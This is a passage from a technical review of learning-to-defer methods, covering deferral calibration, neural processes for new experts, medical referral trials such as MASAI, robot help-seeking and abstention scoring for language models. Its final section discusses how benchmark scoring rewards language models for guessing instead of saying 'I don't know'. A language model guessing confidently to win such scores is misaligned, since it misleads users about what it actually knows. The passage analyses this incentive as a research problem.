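Combining a classifier with an even-handed expert can also produce less fair decisions than either makes alone. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged when they were in African-American English and when they were not. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. It rose to 0.45 when the system chose between them by confidence.

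### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

The rule needs $h(x)$ itself if the penalty for asking the expert changes after training. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the estimate is $\hat h=q_{\text{defer}}/(1-q_{\text{defer}})$. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this exceeds 1 whenever the deferral output exceeds one half, which nothing in the network prevents. When the expert is good, the estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the deferral output, rising from 0.95 at an output of 0.487 to 1.03 at 0.507.

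One experiment simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other half. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Any estimate above the model's confidence sends the image to the expert, so the excess doesn't change where these images go. But a user who subtracts a penalty for asking from an inflated estimate will ask too often.

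Their remedy is to treat each output as a separate yes-or-no question. One output answers whether the label is "cat", another whether it is "dog", and the last whether the expert will be right. If the last output has the score $g(x)$, then

$$\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-g(x))},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, but the deferral rule uses only the largest of them. This one-vs-all loss leads to the same optimal decisions as the original. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, it reduced the calibration error for the expert's correctness to 3.0%, from 7.6% for the original loss with its estimates capped at 1. Accuracy was as good or slightly better.

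The improvement varied. With an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on three, the errors were 1.7% and 3.3%. When the training labels were random, the errors were almost equal. In the skin-lesion test, the expert was another neural network, which also received the patient's details and was right 74% of the time. The one-vs-all estimates of its error were much closer to the truth, but the test provides little evidence about dermatologists' mistakes.

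A softmax can avoid this fault. Mao (2025) describes a later asymmetric version by Cao, Mozannar and colleagues that gives valid probabilities, in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*.

Another weakness is that both losses are proven to lead to the best decisions only if the network can represent any function. In 2023 Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed that with a limited network, both losses can miss a way of dividing cases between the classifier and the expert that would make no errors, even if the network can represent it. This happens because the losses still reward the classifier for fitting cases that the expert could handle. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that versions for several experts have the same problem.

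Mozannar and Sontag ran simulations with linear models and an expert who was good on one of two groups. They reweighted their loss to ignore the true label wherever the expert was right, so that the classifier could concentrate on the rest. Combined accuracy was 6.4 points higher than with separate training, while their standard loss did no better than separate training. However, the reweighted loss lacks the standard loss's guarantee of optimal decisions.

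### Using a neural process for an unfamiliar expert

Each of these systems learns the habits of one expert. If another doctor takes over the shift, the estimates of $h(x)$ are out of date. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) treats each expert as a task, much as a neural process treats each sensor as a task.

1. Before the shift, the new doctor decides a few old cases whose answers are known. Each case gives an input, a true label and the doctor's decision, and together they form the context set.
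2. An encoder turns each of these triples into a vector and averages the vectors into a description of the doctor.
3. The deferral output takes the new case and this description. The classifier doesn't use the description.
4. Training repeats this with many experts, using a loss of the kind Mozannar and Sontag proposed.

A second version uses attention instead of the average, because a doctor who is mediocre overall may be excellent on one kind of lesion.

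The log-loss argument for neural processes implies that the ideal network would estimate the chance that this doctor is right, averaged over the experts in the training population who might have made those decisions. The result is a function-space model of the expert's skill. It does not affect the system's estimate of its own chance of being right, which still comes from an ordinary classifier.

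A simulation shows why the description matters. In one cluster of points, the two classes were mixed half and half, so the model could only guess. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. A system trained for the average expert, who was right 59% of the time, used the same deferral boundary for all three, so it deferred too often to the worst and too rarely to the best. The neural process never deferred to the worst expert and deferred to the best on the whole cluster.

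The image tests used CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions, with 50 decisions per expert for the first two and 140 for the third. The experts were again simulated, and each was always right on one class (five for traffic signs). On the other classes, an expert either gave the right answer, with a probability that ranged from 0.1 to 0.95 between experiments, or guessed. Half of the experts at test time were new. The neural process gave higher combined accuracy than a system for the average expert, and its advantage was largest when the experts differed most. It was also faster, taking 15 seconds to make predictions for 5,000 images, compared with 248 for a method that fine-tuned the network for each expert.

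Fifty decisions give little direct evidence about an expert. Spread evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they give five per class, and an expert who is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting all five right. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, there is about one decision per kind. The network must therefore rely heavily on what it learned in training about how experts differ. This worked when the new experts came from the same simulation as the training experts. Real doctors may differ in ways that the training population doesn't include, or change during a shift, which Tailor and colleagues leave to later work.

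When the network received no expert decisions, it handled nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, which is true only if the model is at least as good as a typical expert. They report the test at an overlap of 0.95, which by their main definition means that every expert is right at least 95% of the time. If that figure is correct, the system rarely deferred even though the experts were very accurate.

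### Referral in medicine

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested referral on photographs of the retina. Their networks detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which images to refer. Britain's National Health Service recommends that screening detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 80% of those without it. The networks exceeded both levels after referring 0% to 20% of the images, depending on the network and the dataset.

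Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) built a harder test in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. One part trains models on American images and tests them on Indian ones. Another leaves the most severe cases out of training. The benchmark again plots how performance on the remaining images changes as the model refers more images to a person.

Both studies measure abstention on the assumption that a doctor would read the referred images. Neither measures how well doctors do on those images, so neither can show whether referral reduces errors overall. If the images are blurred, a doctor may do little better than the network.

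*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, which uses clinicians' past performance to decide when to defer to them. It is trained on the diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true outcome for each past patient. It learns at which scores the clinicians have done better than the model, and defers to them there. On past British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models. CoDoC doesn't use the image, so two patients with the same score get the same decision even if one scan is far more unusual.

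These tests all used stored data. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned women who came for breast screening to one of two groups, and Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported its first results, for about 80,000 women. In one group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

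| | With risk scores | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. This is good evidence that a model's score can safely direct human attention in that programme. It is weaker evidence for deferral, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The system also marked suspicious areas on some images, so the extra cancers found may not be due to how it allocated the readings.

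None of these systems used a deep kernel, a neural process or a PFN. The retinal studies mainly used dropout, ensembles and related Bayesian networks, while CoDoC and MASAI used a single score from an ordinary diagnostic model. The closest medical tests of function-space models are the infant health experiment with DUE, which simulated the referrals, and Rios and Abu-Hanna's test of a mortality model, which involved no referrals.

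Stored data also can't show how deferral changes the expert's decisions. A radiologist who used to see mostly healthy patients may decide differently when every case is one that was too difficult for the model. The estimate of $h(x)$ comes from decisions made before deferral began, so only live use can show whether it still holds.

### Robots that ask for help

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) adds a Gaussian process (GP) to a robot's control network without retraining it. The network, SmolVLA, turns camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position into movements. The method rescales the features that SmolVLA computes for its training demonstrations, then applies the usual GP variance formula with a squared exponential kernel. That formula doesn't use labels, so the method needs only one pass through the demonstrations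 and one matrix calculation.

The tests used a simulator of household tasks. The robot referred the starting situations with the highest variance to a supervisor, a second network trained on more demonstrations. The supervisor succeeded about 80% of the time, while the robot's own network succeeded 24% of the time at first and about half the time after further training. The table compares two versions of the GP, which read features from different parts of the network, with the disagreement between two separately trained networks. A score of 0 means the method did no better than referring at random, and 1 means it referred the situations where the supervisor's observed advantage was greatest.

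| Basis for referral | All situations | Within each task | Within each task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP on the combined inputs | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GP on the features near the output | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 by definition | not tested |

In the first column, counting how many demonstrations the network had seen of each task (last row) worked as well as any uncertainty estimate. Keller and colleagues conclude that the standard test mostly measures whether a method can recognize an untrained task. Within a task, the GPs were barely better than chance. This is partly because luck affects the outcomes. After the further training, about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation.

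Keller and colleagues altered the inputs by rewording instructions, changing the lighting and blacking out cameras, and trained a new supervisor on the same kinds of change. The GP near the output then did better than the two-network method. In the main tests, it had scored 500 situations in about 9 minutes, while the two networks took 39 minutes and the other GP took less than one.

How familiar the inputs looked was still an imperfect guide to whether the robot or the supervisor should act. With the wrist camera blacked out, the robot always failed and the supervisor succeeded half the time, so handing over helped. When something hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the robot. Mild image noise made the inputs look less familiar but did no harm. A GP on the robot's features can't tell these situations apart, because it contains no information about the supervisor.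 It can also miss a fault completely. When the arm reported its position 3 centimetres off, the GP on the combined inputs did no better than chance at detecting the fault, while a separate GP that read only the arm's reported state detected it every time.

Keller and colleagues haven't tested with real robots or human helpers. Their supervisor also restarts the task from the beginning, whereas a person would often have to take over while the arm is in the middle of a movement.

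### Language models and the reward for guessing

In *Plex*, Dustin Tran, Jeremiah Liu and colleagues (2022) added uncertainty estimates to large pretrained models by combining an ensemble whose members share most of their weights with a probabilistic output layer. In some versions this is a GP layer like SNGP's. They tested vision and language models on ten types of task over 40 datasets, including abstention, and reported large improvements over earlier methods. Since Plex changes several things at once, the overall results don't show how much the GP layer contributes. In the abstention tests, no person took the rejected cases.

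A language model can have useful uncertainty and still answer every question, if its training rewards that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

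They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1-t$.

An article that OpenAI published with the paper compares two of its 2025 models, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The second answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ordinary scoring puts o4-mini ahead. With a threshold of 50%, where a mistake loses one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini does much better, averaging $-0.04$ against $-0.51$ for o4-mini.

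The incentive is real, but the argument doesn't show how much of the guessing it causes. Measuring that would take an experiment that trained models under both the original scoring and a changed version. A penalty also helps only if the model's uncertainty estimates identify which answers are likely to be wrong. It gives a reason to use those estimates, whether they come from a GP layer or anything else, but doesn't improve them.

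Even the corrected scoring is wrong for deferral, because it gives no points for "I don't know" regardless of who is available to answer instead. On the ordinary scale of one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, handing a case to an expert is worth $h(x)-c$, where $h(x)$ is the expert's chance of being right and $c$ is the penalty for asking. If the model has a 0.85 chance of being right, the expert has a 0.95 chance and the penalty is 0.06, handing over is worth 0.89 points and answering is worth 0.85. A test that gives no points for handing over would train the model to answer the case itself.
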